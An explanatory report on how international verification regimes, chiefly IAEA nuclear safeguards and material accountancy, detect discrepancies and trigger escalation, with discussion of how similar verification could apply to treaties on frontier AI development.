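# Monitoring and Escalation Triggers in International Verification Regimes, and Their Application to Frontier AI

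## What does an international verification regime do?

An international verification regime is the set of rules, institutions and techniques that states use to check whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it. Most such regimes were developed for weapons agreements. A state that has promised not to build nuclear bombs, to scrap its chemical weapons, or to limit its missiles to a fixed number lets outsiders inspect some of its sites and records, and in exchange learns something about what the other parties are doing. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, defined verification in *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003) as collecting and studying information to judge whether the parties are keeping their agreement. This requires judgement because inspectors almost never find a bomb and can never directly observe that none exists. They rely on indirect evidence, such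 as whether account books match the stock, whether seals are intact, and whether officials let them in.

### From obligation to response

Nearly every regime runs through the same sequence: obligation, declaration, checking, assessment, response.

The obligation is what the parties have promised, and its wording determines much of how the rest of the regime works. A total ban is easier to check than a numerical limit because a single item found anywhere is a violation. According to UNIDIR, this consideration encouraged American and Soviet negotiators to give up all their intermediate-range nuclear missiles in the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty rather than keep a few.

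Each party then makes a declaration, a formal report of the materials, sites or activities that the agreement covers. The verifier (the body or state that does the checking) can compare this declaration with what it finds. Specialists call a declaration correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it leaves out nothing that belongs in it. Ola Dahlman, who spent more than two decades leading international work on monitoring nuclear tests, wrote in UNIDIR's *Arms control verification* (2010) that correctness is fairly straightforward to verify and completeness far more difficult. An inspector can go to a declared store and measure what is in it, but does not know where to look for an undeclared one.

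Checking combines instruments, such as cameras, seals, seismic sensors and satellites, with visits by inspectors. For nuclear material, it also includes material accountancy, in which inspectors compare the recorded stock with the measured stock. In the assessment that follows, analysts combine the findings and decide whether an anomaly is a clerical mistake, a disagreement over what the treaty means, or a breach, and whether any breach was intentional.

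Responses usually escalate in steps. Under the multilateral treaties, as UNIDIR described them, inspectorate officials raise small infringements directly with the state. The head of the organisation may take up more serious ones, the governing body may approve an investigation, and the matter may ultimately reach the UN General Assembly or the Security Council. An escalation trigger is an event, measurement or refusal that permits or requires a move to a more intrusive or more political step. Examples include a shortfall in a stock and the refusal of a compulsory inspection, which states may treat as a violation in itself, whatever the site contains.

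Not every treaty has the whole sequence. The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention has no verification regime, and a party that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council without an inspectorate investigating first.

### Detecting, deterring, reassuring

Verification serves to detect violations, to deter them, and to let parties that comply show that they do.

Detection is useful only if it comes in time. When the US Senate considered the INF Treaty in 1988, the American ambassador Paul Nitze, quoted by Dahlman, defined verification as "effective" if the United States would detect any militarily significant violation early enough to respond and deny the other side the benefit. A regime can miss small violations and still meet that standard. How early it must detect a significant violation depends on how quickly the violator could gain an advantage from it.

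Deterrence does not require reliable detection, because a government thinking of cheating does not know what inspectors will notice or what foreign satellites and informants have already seen. General Shalikashvili, who reviewed the nuclear test ban treaty for the US president, argued that monitoring therefore has value well below the level at which it reliably catches violations, in a grey area where the evader cannot count on escaping detection. But UNIDIR conceded that a verification system can do little against a government willing to bear the consequences of being caught.

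The chance to demonstrate compliance matters most to the large majority of states, which are not cheating and want their neighbours to believe it. However, a state can also open its declared sites to inspection, get clean results, and present them as proof of compliance across the whole country, even though they cover only the declared sites.

No verification regime aims for certainty. Continuously monitoring every chemical plant in the world would come close to it for chemical weapons, but would be enormously expensive. In UNIDIR's view, declarations, data analysis and random inspections give adequate assurance for far less money. Secrecy also limits verification, because inspectors in a factory or on a military base see things unrelated to the treaty, and a government that wants to inspect its rivals closely normally has to accept equally close inspection.

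Verification ends in a judgement about what a party has done. Enforcement is the separate step in which other states act to make that party stop, by means ranging from diplomatic pressure to sanctions and military force. The distinction is as old as nuclear safeguards. Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea (2020), in *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism*, trace the idea of safeguards to a declaration of November 1945, in which the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada called for them but warned that no such system could by itself stop a nation bent on aggression from making atomic weapons. Verification and enforcement depend on each other. Deterrence requires a penalty, so a regime can fail even if its inspectors do everything right, and governments that want to impose a penalty need findings that others will believe.

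### The International Atomic Energy Agency

Most attempts at ambitious verification have concerned nuclear weapons (Baker 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). The institution with the widest reach is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, which governments founded in 1957 to promote nuclear energy and keep it out of military use. Its main task today comes from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. Under the treaty, almost every state without nuclear weapons has promised never to acquire them and must accept the agency's checks on its nuclear material. The IAEA says these checks, called safeguards, are meant to deter states from acquiring nuclear weapons by detecting any misuse of nuclear material or technology early.

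The inspectors work in the agency's Department of Safeguards. In 2025, the agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, checked more than 24,000 seals, maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The Director General, currently Rafael Mariano Grossi, heads the agency, and a 35-member Board of Governors oversees him (Associated Press, *Ukraine criticizes IAEA plan to appoint Russian official to senior post*, 2026). The Board's members are states, which affects what happens to an inspector's finding.

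Carlson and colleagues explain that, under the agency's founding statute, inspectors determine whether a state is complying and the Director General reports any non-compliance to the Board. If the Board finds non-compliance, it calls on the state to remedy it and must report the case to all member states, the General Assembly and the Security Council. The Security Council can impose sanctions or order military action. A technical finding therefore becomes an accusation only if the Board, a committee of governments, endorses it. The Board and the Security Council may also receive the same information together, as they did with the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a June 2026 report on Iran that Grossi addressed to both.

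Inspectors' access depends on which agreements a state has in force. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a state without nuclear weapons puts all its nuclear material under IAEA checks. Inspectors audit records, measure material, and install seals and cameras, but on routine inspections they may go only to "strategic points", the places through which nuclear material is expected to flow. A state may also choose to conclude an Additional Protocol, which requires it to report on its uranium mines, nuclear waste sites, fuel-cycle research and manufacture of sensitive equipment as well. Inspectors may then visit many more places, usually on 24 hours' notice but sometimes on two hours' notice, according to the IAEA's overview of safeguards. This access helps them look for undeclared activities.

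The IAEA counted 191 states with safeguards agreements in force at the end of June 2025, 144 of which also had an Additional Protocol. The agency's strongest finding is the broader conclusion, that all nuclear material in a state remained in peaceful activities. Reaching it takes time, even when a state has both agreements in force. In its report on 2025, the IAEA drew that conclusion for 75 states, while 63 others with both agreements were still under evaluation, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026).

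### Other ways of organising the work

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, checks declared chemical weapons, their destruction, and industrial plants whose products could be used to make new ones. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), in Vienna, operates a worldwide network of stations that detect the tremors, sound waves and radioactive traces of nuclear explosions, although its treaty has not entered into force. The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, verified their bilateral treaties without an agency by exchanging data on their missiles, watching each other by satellite and, under several of the treaties, inspecting each other's sites.

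That last arrangement is typical of agreements between two states. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. The parties did the inspecting themselves 95% of the time in bilateral treaties, while multilateral treaties used an institution's inspectors in 47.4% of cases. Mutual visits are harder to coordinate among a hundred governments than between two, and a party under suspicion has a harder time dismissing a neutral secretariat as politically motivated. The figures show what states were willing to sign, not necessarily what worked best, but they suggest that an AI agreement between two powers would look quite different from one among many.

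### The vocabulary of AI

An AI model that such an agreement would cover is a very large mathematical function. Its behaviour depends on its weights, an enormous collection of numbers that developers set by training. During training, software runs large amounts of data through the model and gradually adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. Running the model means computing an answer to a request without changing the weights. Training a leading model is slow and expensive, but the finished weights are a computer file, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model without having trained it.

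Both activities use chips designed for this sort of arithmetic. Companies install them by the thousand in data centres, buildings that provide power, cooling and network connections. Compute is the computing power that the chips supply. The amount used in training is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is roughly a single addition or multiplication. Suppose a chip performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and a developer runs 10,000 of these chips for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The total is 10<sup>15</sup> × 10<sup>4</sup> × 8.64 × 10<sup>6</sup> = 8.64 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. A real training run would total less, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

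Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that compute is easier to control verifiably than data and algorithms, the other main ingredients of AI, because chips are physical objects. But the amount of compute that went into a model doesn't establish what the model can do. Finding that out requires a capability evaluation, a test of whether the model can, for instance, help to build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack. One of Baker's sample rules requires developers to halt the training of a large model once its offensive cyber capabilities reach a set level on an objective benchmark. To check compliance, a verifier would have to know that the training was happening and then measure the abilities of an unfinished model that belongs to somebody else.

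No international verification regime for AI exists as of December 2026. No treaty obliges states to declare their data centres or training runs, and no inspectorate has a right to visit them. The United States and China have agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, but it creates no such obligation or right. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, writing after a workshop in April 2026, asked only what inspections a hypothetical AI treaty would need. Harack and colleagues judge that rules about computations in data centres could not be verified if states adopted them today, but probably could be after five years of serious effort.

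Even with better tools, inspectors would still face the difficulty that nuclear inspectors have with completeness. Suppose a country has a hidden programme with probability *p*, and a search would detect such a programme with probability *d* and never raise a false alarm. If the search finds nothing, the probability that a programme exists falls to *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*). With invented values of 10% for *p* and 80% for *d*, that is about 2%. It reaches zero only if the search cannot miss, and nobody knows *d* precisely because it depends on how well the other side hides. Baker found no known major failures in the strongest widely used systems of nuclear verification, but that count would not include undiscovered violations.

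A verifier of uranium or chips has to work without proof that nothing is hidden. What can it responsibly conclude when an incomplete search finds nothing, and which discrepancies or refusals should oblige other states to act?

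## How does a declared inventory reveal that something is missing?

Material accountancy compares recorded stock with measured stock, much like a company's stock audit. The operator records everything that comes in and goes out, counts the stock from time to time and tries to explain any difference, while an outside auditor checks both the records and the count. In the 2022 edition of its safeguards glossary, the IAEA describes accountancy as the measure of fundamental importance, with seals and cameras in support.

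The stock is uranium and plutonium. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that matters for a bomb. Enrichment plants raise that share, typically to about 4% for power-reactor fuel. Enriched uranium with less than 20% uranium-235 is called low-enriched, and specialists generally consider it unsuitable for weapons. At 20% or more, it is called high-enriched. Plutonium forms in uranium fuel while a reactor runs, and reprocessing plants extract it by dissolving the spent fuel. Some factories then mix plutonium oxide with uranium oxide to make new reactor fuel, called mixed-oxide fuel.

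### Closing the balance

Accountancy needs a boundary, so the agency uses a plant's design information to define one or more material balance areas. An area can be a store, a reactor or one part of a factory, as long as the operator can measure everything that crosses its boundary and, when necessary, everything inside it. The operator measures the flows at fixed points and keeps a running ledger. The state reports each month's changes to the agency within 30 days of the month's end.

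At the end of the accounting period, usually a year, the operator takes a physical inventory by weighing and sampling the material on hand. The state then sends the agency a physical inventory listing, which gives the identity, composition and quantity of each batch. Inspectors arrive during the stocktaking or soon after, compare the operator's list with the ledger, and measure a selection of the items.

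The two sets of figures meet in one equation:

MUF = beginning inventory + additions − removals − ending inventory

Material unaccounted for (MUF) is the amount that should be present according to the books minus the amount the operator found. The book amount is the starting inventory plus receipts, minus shipments. Suppose an area starts the year with 120 kg of plutonium, receives 900 kg and ships out 880 kg. According to the books, it should then hold 140 kg. If the operator finds 137 kg, MUF is 3 kg. A negative MUF means the operator found more than expected.

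Whether 3 kg is worrying depends on the type of plant. Most reactors hold their material in numbered fuel assemblies that stay intact, so MUF should be exactly zero, and anything else points to a clerical mistake or a missing item. In a bulk-handling plant, where the material moves through the equipment as powder, liquid or gas, the IAEA expects a nonzero MUF even if everybody is honest.

### Why the balance misses zero

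Some of the material stays in the plant where nobody can weigh it. Powder sticks to pipes, filters and the walls of cabinets, and the operator has to estimate this hold-up from models of the equipment. Regular maintenance recovers part of it, but the rest may come out only when workers dismantle the plant decades later.

The measurements are also imperfect, and the effect on the annual total depends on whether the errors are random or systematic. Suppose that a plant measures 8,000 kg of plutonium a year in 100 batches of 80 kg, and that each measurement is typically off by 1%, or 0.8 kg. If the errors are random, some batches read high and others low, and the uncertainty in the annual total is only about 8 kg (0.8 × √100). If a badly calibrated instrument is off by 1% in the same direction every time, the errors add up to 80 kg. Repeating the measurements reduces only the random error.

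Statisticians combine the errors in all four terms of the equation into a standard error for MUF, written σ. If the errors are independent, σ² is the sum of their squares. The IAEA publishes the values of σ that it expects a well-run plant to achieve, based on operating experience in the 1970s: 0.2% for uranium enrichment, 0.5% for making plutonium fuel, 1% for plutonium reprocessing, 4% for stores of scrap and 25% for stores of waste.

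The standard error then sets the alarm level. The analyst assumes that nothing is missing and asks how often measurement error alone would produce a MUF as large as the one observed. If the errors follow a bell curve, the MUF would fall within 2σ of zero about 95% of the time and within 3σ about 99.7% of the time. A MUF outside the chosen limits triggers an investigation. The agency chooses in advance how often this should happen when nothing is missing, which is called the false-alarm probability. In an earlier edition of the glossary, the IAEA (2002) put it at 5% or less; the current edition gives 1% as an example.

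A MUF above the alarm level makes measurement error an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't identify the right one. A MUF below it proves little if σ is large. Analysts also sum MUF over several years, because random errors should partly cancel, while a small theft repeated every year would accumulate.

### How much matters, and how soon

The alarm level depends on how well a plant measures its material, not on how much a bomb needs. The agency's measure of how much a bomb needs is the significant quantity, the approximate amount of nuclear material from which it cannot rule out that one nuclear explosive could be made. This figure allows for material lost in conversion and machining, so it differs from a critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction.

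Each kind of material also has a timeliness goal, the time within which the agency aims to detect a diversion. The goals are based on conversion times, estimates of how long a state would need to turn the material into finished metal parts for a weapon.

| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or high-enriched uranium, not irradiated | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal; 1–3 weeks from oxides and other compounds | One month |
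| Plutonium or high-enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | The same | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

Spent fuel gets a longer deadline than separated plutonium because it is intensely radioactive and a state would have to reprocess it first. Low-enriched uranium gets longer still because it needs further enrichment. According to the IAEA, planners estimate conversion times by assuming that the state already has every facility it needs, has rehearsed the process with substitute metals, and has built and tested the rest of the bomb. The estimates exclude the time needed to transport the material and complete final assembly.

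The two kinds of goal correspond to different ways of diverting material. A state might take a whole significant quantity at once, which the IAEA calls an abrupt diversion, or remove a little at a time until it has enough, which is a protracted diversion. Inspectors visit between annual inventories to detect an abrupt diversion within the timeliness goal. A protracted diversion should show up when the operator closes the annual balance, but it may go undetected.

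### Checking a store of containers

A state that takes declared material can falsify its books by leaving the missing material on the list. The material balance equation then balances, because the false ending inventory matches the ledger, and inspectors can discover the theft only by measuring a container from which material was taken.

Take a store of 400 identical containers, each holding 2 kg of plutonium. To obtain 8 kg, the state must empty four of them. How many should an inspector check? If the inspector picks *n* of the *N* containers at random, the chance of missing any particular one is 1 − *n*/*N*, and the chance of missing all *d* of the empty ones is roughly (1 − *n*/*N*)<sup>d</sup>. Setting that equal to β, the acceptable probability of failure, and solving for *n* gives the agency's sampling formula:

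*n* = *N*(1 − β<sup>1/d</sup>)

For a 90% chance of detection, β is 0.1. With *N* = 400 and *d* = 4, the formula gives 400 × (1 − 0.1<sup>1/4</sup>) = 175.06, which the IAEA rounds up, so its inspectors would check 176 containers. The IAEA also uses detection levels of 50% and 20%, which would need only 64 and 22 containers, so going from a 50% to a 90% chance nearly triples the number to check.

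A more careful thief would take less from each container. If 1 kg is taken from each of eight containers, the total is still 8 kg, but the formula gives only 101 checks because eight containers are now short. If 100 grams is taken from each of 80, the number falls to 12. But smaller shortfalls are harder to measure. Almost any radiation detector can tell a full container from an empty one, but the inspector now has to detect a 5% shortfall. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International put the uncertainty at 1% to 10% for instruments that measure a sealed item from outside, and at 0.1% to 1% for chemical analysis in a laboratory. Inspectors therefore split their sample, checking many items quickly for large shortfalls and sending material from a few to the laboratory.

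The formula also assumes that the containers stay as they are during the inspection. A state could refill the empty ones with plutonium borrowed from another site and return it afterwards. To prevent this, the agency sometimes inspects two or more sites at the same time.

### Checking a plant that handles eight tonnes a year

The other way for a state to hide a theft is to record the lower ending inventory truthfully and let the loss appear in MUF, hoping analysts will attribute it to measurement error. Checking more containers won't expose the theft, because every entry is correct.

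A reprocessing plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year with a 1% standard error in its measurements has an uncertainty of 80 kg. If the agency accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and tests only for losses, the alarm level is 1.645 standard errors, or about 132 kg. A real loss of exactly 132 kg would trigger the alarm only half the time, since measurement error is as likely to lower the result as to raise it. For a 95% chance of detection, the loss must be another 1.645 standard errors higher, so the smallest loss the test reliably detects is 3.29 × 80, or about 263 kg (33 significant quantities).

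A loss of one significant quantity (8 kg) would barely raise the chance of an alarm, from 5% when nothing is missing to about 6%. A loss of 80 kg, enough for ten bombs by the agency's reckoning, would trigger the alarm only about a quarter of the time.

Moving the alarm level cannot solve this, because any change that lowers one error rate raises the other. An alarm set to catch an 8 kg loss 95% of the time would also sound in about 94% of years when nothing was missing. Cutting false alarms to 1% would raise the smallest reliably detectable loss to about 318 kg. Only better measurement can lower both error rates. To catch an 8 kg loss reliably, the standard error would have to fall to about 2.4 kg, or 0.03% of what the plant handles.

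Nothing of that kind is in prospect. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman noted in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (2014) that the expected error for reprocessing was 1% in 1990 and still 1% in 2001, and the 2022 glossary has the same figure. Some plants may do better than the benchmark, but Shirley Johnson, who had led the agency's safeguards project for Japan's large Rokkasho reprocessing plant, acknowledged in 2006 that even an error of 0.7% to 0.8% would leave the plant far from the goal.

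False alarms interrupt production, and Kuperman and colleagues point out that operators who hear too many may ignore them or switch off the equipment. The agency's outside experts, the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, recommended a detection probability of 90% to 95% with false alarms below 5%. Large plants could not meet that standard for a single significant quantity (8 kg of plutonium), so the agency adopted a looser one, based on the smallest loss that a given plant's accounts could be expected to reveal. For a plant taking in 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, Kuperman and colleagues put that loss at 246 kg of plutonium, close to the result above. They complain that the agency lowered the standard to fit the instruments. This is accurate, but the agency had no instruments that would have met the original standard. It could have admitted that a large plant's accounts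 cannot reliably reveal a loss of 8 kg, and relied on other measures there.

### Seals, cameras and process monitoring

The main alternative to relying on weighing alone is to watch the material as well, which specialists call containment and surveillance. Containment means walls, tanks and casks, usually with a seal on the opening, that prevent anyone from reaching or moving the material undetected. Surveillance means observation by cameras or inspectors.

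The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses seals and unattended radiation detectors to preserve continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where declared items are and whether anybody has touched them. An inspector who has measured a container can seal it and, a year later, check only the seal. Some seals are simple devices with unique markings, while others log every opening electronically. Where remeasuring would be difficult, the agency normally uses two monitoring methods, so that the failure of one does not break the record. At reactors that refuel while running, for example, radiation detectors count the spent fuel bundles on their way to the storage pool.

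Staff sometimes break seals by accident and cameras fail, so a broken seal or a gap in the video does not prove that material is missing. But the agency can no longer rely on last year's measurement, and it normally settles the matter by measuring the material again. Restoring continuity of knowledge is therefore much harder than maintaining it, especially when the material is in a welded cask or a running reactor.

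The same seals and cameras can cover less of a bulk-handling plant. Operators can seal tanks of plutonium solution, and cameras can watch spent fuel as it moves from the pool to the machine that chops it up. But Kuperman and colleagues observe that much of a reprocessing plant consists of pipes, valves and pumps that no camera or seal can cover.

Process monitoring partly fills this gap. In near-real-time accountancy, the operator keeps a continuous record of what is in each piece of equipment and closes the balance every few weeks or even weekly, so less material passes through between balances. In the eight-tonne plant, a month's throughput is about 670 kg, and 1% of that is under 7 kg, so a large sudden loss would be much easier to detect than in an annual total. But the stock inside the equipment is difficult to measure. A full physical inventory of a large plant takes about a week, so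 the operator can't take one every week and has to rely on instruments that measure the material in place. One such system at Rokkasho had an uncertainty of 6%. A slow theft is also still hard to detect, because systematic errors accumulate from month to month along with the losses.

Inspectors also visit some fuel factories at random and on short notice. The operator files its figures in a secure electronic mailbox each day, and the inspectors check the latest entries. The arrangement deters falsification because the operator must commit to its figures before knowing which day the inspectors will choose, but it does not make the scales more accurate.

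The IAEA calculates detection probabilities for its accountancy but has no comparable figure for the whole system of cameras, seals and surprise visits. The claim that these measures make up for an error of 80 kg therefore rests on judgement. That judgement is reasonable where the plutonium has few ways out of the building and each has a monitor, and weaker where inspectors have to rely on the operator's description of the pipework.

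### Large balances at real plants

Discrepancies of more than one significant quantity have gone unexplained for years at several bulk-handling plants. Much of the record that Kuperman and colleagues compiled comes from Japan, which cooperated closely with inspectors.

At a mixed-oxide fuel plant in Tokai, which opened in 1988, plutonium powder collected inside the gloveboxes, the enclosed cabinets in which staff handle it. The operator and the American laboratory at Los Alamos developed a system for measuring the deposits from outside, but the overall measurements still had an uncertainty of about 15%. By 1994, MUF had grown to about 69 kg. Since 15% of 69 kg is more than 10 kg, the agency could not exclude the loss of a significant quantity with 95% confidence, even if all the missing plutonium was stuck in the gloveboxes. It asked the operator to cut them open. The operator resisted until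 an advocacy group in Washington, the Nuclear Control Institute, made the dispute public. The operator then shut the plant and spent $100 million replacing the gloveboxes. In November 1996 it announced that MUF was below 10 kg, though not below 8 kg.

The older reprocessing plant at Tokai had a larger gap. In January 2003, Japan acknowledged that since 1977 the plant had recovered 206 kg less plutonium than the shippers had estimated was in the spent fuel. That was about 25 significant quantities and nearly 3% of everything the plant had processed. A few months later, Japan reduced the figure to 59 kg by attributing 106 kg to liquid waste, 12 kg to the metal casings of the fuel and 29 kg to radioactive decay. The explanation is physically plausible, since plutonium does decay and end up in waste, but Kuperman and colleagues question how Japan reached such exact numbers for material that is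 so hard to measure.

European plants with advanced equipment had similar trouble. Euratom, the European nuclear authority, inspected these plants, and its timeliness criteria match the agency's. A 2005 audit at Sellafield in England found 29.6 kg of plutonium unaccounted for. The company said the figure did not mean anyone had removed material. At Cadarache in France, the operator of a closed fuel plant estimated that about 8 kg of plutonium remained in its gloveboxes. Workers had collected 22 kg by October 2009, and the French Atomic Energy Commission thought the total might reach 39 kg.

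In another case at Sellafield, the material really had left its place. A pipe in the THORP reprocessing plant leaked for about eight months before anyone found the leak, and 83 cubic metres of dissolved fuel containing some 190 kg of plutonium ran out inside the plant. The company had told an IAEA symposium in 2001 that near-real-time accountancy was fully operational at THORP. Its accountants did notice a problem before the safety detectors registered it, and several of those detectors were broken. But that was in March 2005, months after the leak began, and the company took another month to find the leak. The timeliness goal for separated plutonium is one month.

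None of these cases involved a proven diversion. In most of them the plutonium turned out to be in the equipment or the waste, or the operator could plausibly say that it was. But they show that a large discrepancy can persist for years at a cooperative plant before anyone can say whether it is harmless, and a government that wanted to divert plutonium could offer the same explanations about plutonium stuck in gloveboxes.

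The agency's own performance figures look better, but they measure whether inspectors completed the prescribed checks, not whether those checks could have caught a loss of 8 kg. *A return to transparent safeguards reporting* (Heinonen, 2017), a review by a former head of the Department of Safeguards, reproduced the results for 2000. Inspectors fully met the quantity goal at 88% of the 276 facilities with plutonium or high-enriched uranium, and the timeliness goal at 85%. The results were worse at the plants that matter most, where inspectors fully met the quantity goal at three of four reprocessing plants and six of nine enrichment plants. These shortfalls are not evidence of diversion. By 2015, according to Heinonen, the agency's annual implementation report no longer gave figures on how often it met the goals.

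### Are the quantities too large and the deadlines too slow?

Critics argue that the goals would be too lax even if inspectors met them all. In *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, Cochran (2005) repeated a proposal by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, to cut the significant quantities for plutonium and high-enriched uranium to about an eighth of their present values. The group estimated that a state with little technical skill could build a 20-kiloton weapon with 6 kg of plutonium, and a highly skilled one could do it with 3 kg. A one-kiloton weapon might need only 1 kg. According to Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, the US Department of Energy uses a figure of 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's.

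The figure for low-enriched uranium is also problematic. Cochran calculated that a state could further enrich one significant quantity of uranium from just under the 20% line to produce about 80 kg of weapon-grade uranium, or roughly three significant quantities of high-enriched uranium.

Cochran accepted the estimate of 7 to 10 days for turning metal into bomb parts, which fits his estimate that Los Alamos made the last uranium components of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. He was puzzled that the goal for detecting such a theft is a month. A state could finish the parts weeks before an inspector was due. He added that limited funds and resistance from member states kept actual inspections even less frequent than the goals implied.

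But Cochran also considered both the conversion time and the goal far too short for diplomacy, because ten days would not be enough for the agency's staff to write a report and for the Board to take it to the Security Council. If that is right, more frequent inspections cannot fully solve the problem. Once a state holds separated plutonium and the rest of the bomb is ready, no realistic schedule gives other governments much time to respond, and the remedy would be to limit who has the material. Kuperman and colleagues similarly advised against building more reprocessing and mixed-oxide fuel plants until safeguards could meet their own goals.

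Defenders of the numbers reply that they were never safety limits. The advisory group that proposed them in 1977 described them as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, and the agency accepted them on those terms. Moore stresses that a significant quantity is neither the minimum for a bomb nor an estimate of a typical bomb's contents. Because the quantity determines how often inspectors must visit, halving the plutonium value to 4 kg would require about twice as many inspections from an agency that is chronically short of money. Any change therefore becomes a political dispute among the states that fund the agency.

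Under the sampling formula, a lower significant quantity would require inspectors to check more containers. If it were 4 kg, a state would need to empty only two of the 400 containers in the store to obtain that amount, and inspectors would have to check 274 instead of 176. If it were 1 kg, they would have to check 360. The extra checks would give real protection at the store, but a lower value would add almost nothing to what the annual balance can detect at the eight-tonne plant. The smallest reliably detectable loss there would still be 263 kg, which the agency would describe as 66 significant quantities of 4 kg instead of the present 33.

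The defenders are right about where the numbers came from, but the agency also uses them to report its findings. The quantity goal exists so that the agency can conclude that nobody diverted one significant quantity or more. Governments that read this conclusion will treat 8 kg as the line between safe and unsafe, whatever the planners intended. Moore himself concedes that if a state could build a weapon with less, there is arguably a hole in the system that the agency should acknowledge and keep under review.

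The agency can also relax the goals. Once it has drawn the broader conclusion for a state, having found no sign of hidden activities, it may allow longer detection times and carry out fewer checks at some declared plants. The reasoning is that stolen material is of little use without a hidden plant to process it. Kuperman and colleagues object that this requires great confidence in the agency's ability to find every such plant in the country, and that the thief might send the material abroad to be processed.

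## What can inspectors conclude about what was never declared?

Inspectors who find a secret enrichment plant have evidence that the state has hidden something, and they can photograph the plant, take samples and show the results to other governments. If they search a building and find it empty, they know only that the plant is not in that building. If they find nothing anywhere, they can only describe how thoroughly they looked, and the same would be true of a search for undeclared AI data centres. Material accountancy does not help, because it starts from a declared stock, and a plant that was never declared has no such stock to check.

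Inspectors have difficulty establishing what an undeclared building was once it has been destroyed. Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in Syria in 2007. In its *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024), the IAEA still concluded only that the building was very likely a reactor Syria should have declared.

### What a clean year is worth

Evidence of absence does accumulate. Imagine 1,000 states, each with a 10% chance of having a secret nuclear programme, and suppose that each year's checks find half of the programmes still hidden. About 100 of the states are cheating. After one year, inspectors have caught 50 of them, and 950 states have a clean record. Since 50 of those 950 are cheating, a state with one clean year has a 5.3% chance of having a programme. After three clean years the chance is 1.4%, and after five it is about 0.35%. With *p* as the starting probability and *d* as the chance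 of detection in a year, the earlier formula for a single search extends to *n* clean years:

*p*(1 − *d*)<sup>*n*</sup> / (1 − *p* + *p*(1 − *d*)<sup>*n*</sup>)

The formula treats each year's chance of finding the programme as independent, but inspectors use much the same methods each year, so whatever hid a programme from them once may hide it again. Suppose one secret programme in five is undetectable by these methods, perhaps because it is in a tunnel and uses only domestically made equipment, and inspectors have a 62.5% chance each year of finding any of the others. They still find half of all programmes in the first year. In the most extreme case, half of the programmes are certain to be found in the first year and the other half are undetectable, so further years of inspection find nothing more.

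| Clean years | Each year is a fresh chance | One programme in five is undetectable | Half are undetectable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 1.4% | 2.6% | 5.3% |
| 5 | 0.35% | 2.2% | 5.3% |
| 100 | practically zero | 2.2% | 5.3% |

All three columns start from the same first-year result, so a verifier cannot tell from that result which column applies. If the checks have a blind spot, repeating them for more years will not remove it, but a different kind of check might.

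A clean record also goes out of date. If a state without a programme has a 1% chance of starting one in any year, the probability in the first column stops falling at about 1%, however long the record is.

The conclusion also depends on how likely a programme seemed before inspections began. Five clean years, each with an independent chance of detection, cut the odds of a programme by a factor of 32. That reduces a starting probability of 50% to about 3%, and one of 10% to about 0.35%. Two governments can therefore accept the same inspection results and still disagree about how likely the state is to have a programme.

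All these numbers are invented, and real ones are hard to find. Hibbs, Kuchinov and colleagues write in *IAEA Safeguards*, a joint paper by American and Russian specialists, that it would be useful to learn how the agency measures its performance in looking for undeclared activities. Without such a measure, outsiders can't say what *d* is, or how much of it carries over from one year to the next.

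### How Iraq changed the question

For the first 20 years of comprehensive safeguards, inspectors hardly looked for undeclared activities. They worked facility by facility. At a declared research reactor, they checked that nobody was secretly producing plutonium, but they did not try to find out whether the state had nuclear material elsewhere.

Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement but was running a secret weapons programme during those years. Inspectors discovered it in 1991, after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, when the Security Council's ceasefire terms gave them far wider powers. Until then, the agency's annual statements had generally reported that nobody had diverted safeguarded material. Such a statement can be accurate about every declared item even if the country is building a bomb. Hibbs and colleagues recount that the agency conceded in its statement for 1991 that "non-compliance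 with agreements could occur without detection", particularly at undeclared facilities.

The discovery started an argument over whether the agency had failed to use its powers or had never had them. Rockwood, in *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, argues that the agency had the powers from the beginning. She worked on safeguards law at the IAEA from 1985 to 2013, so she is defending a position she helped develop, but the documents support her. The standard text of the agreements gives the agency "the right and the obligation" to ensure that safeguards apply to all nuclear material in peaceful use. In 1970 and 1971, its drafters considered and rejected a proposal to limit inspections to the material a state had reported.

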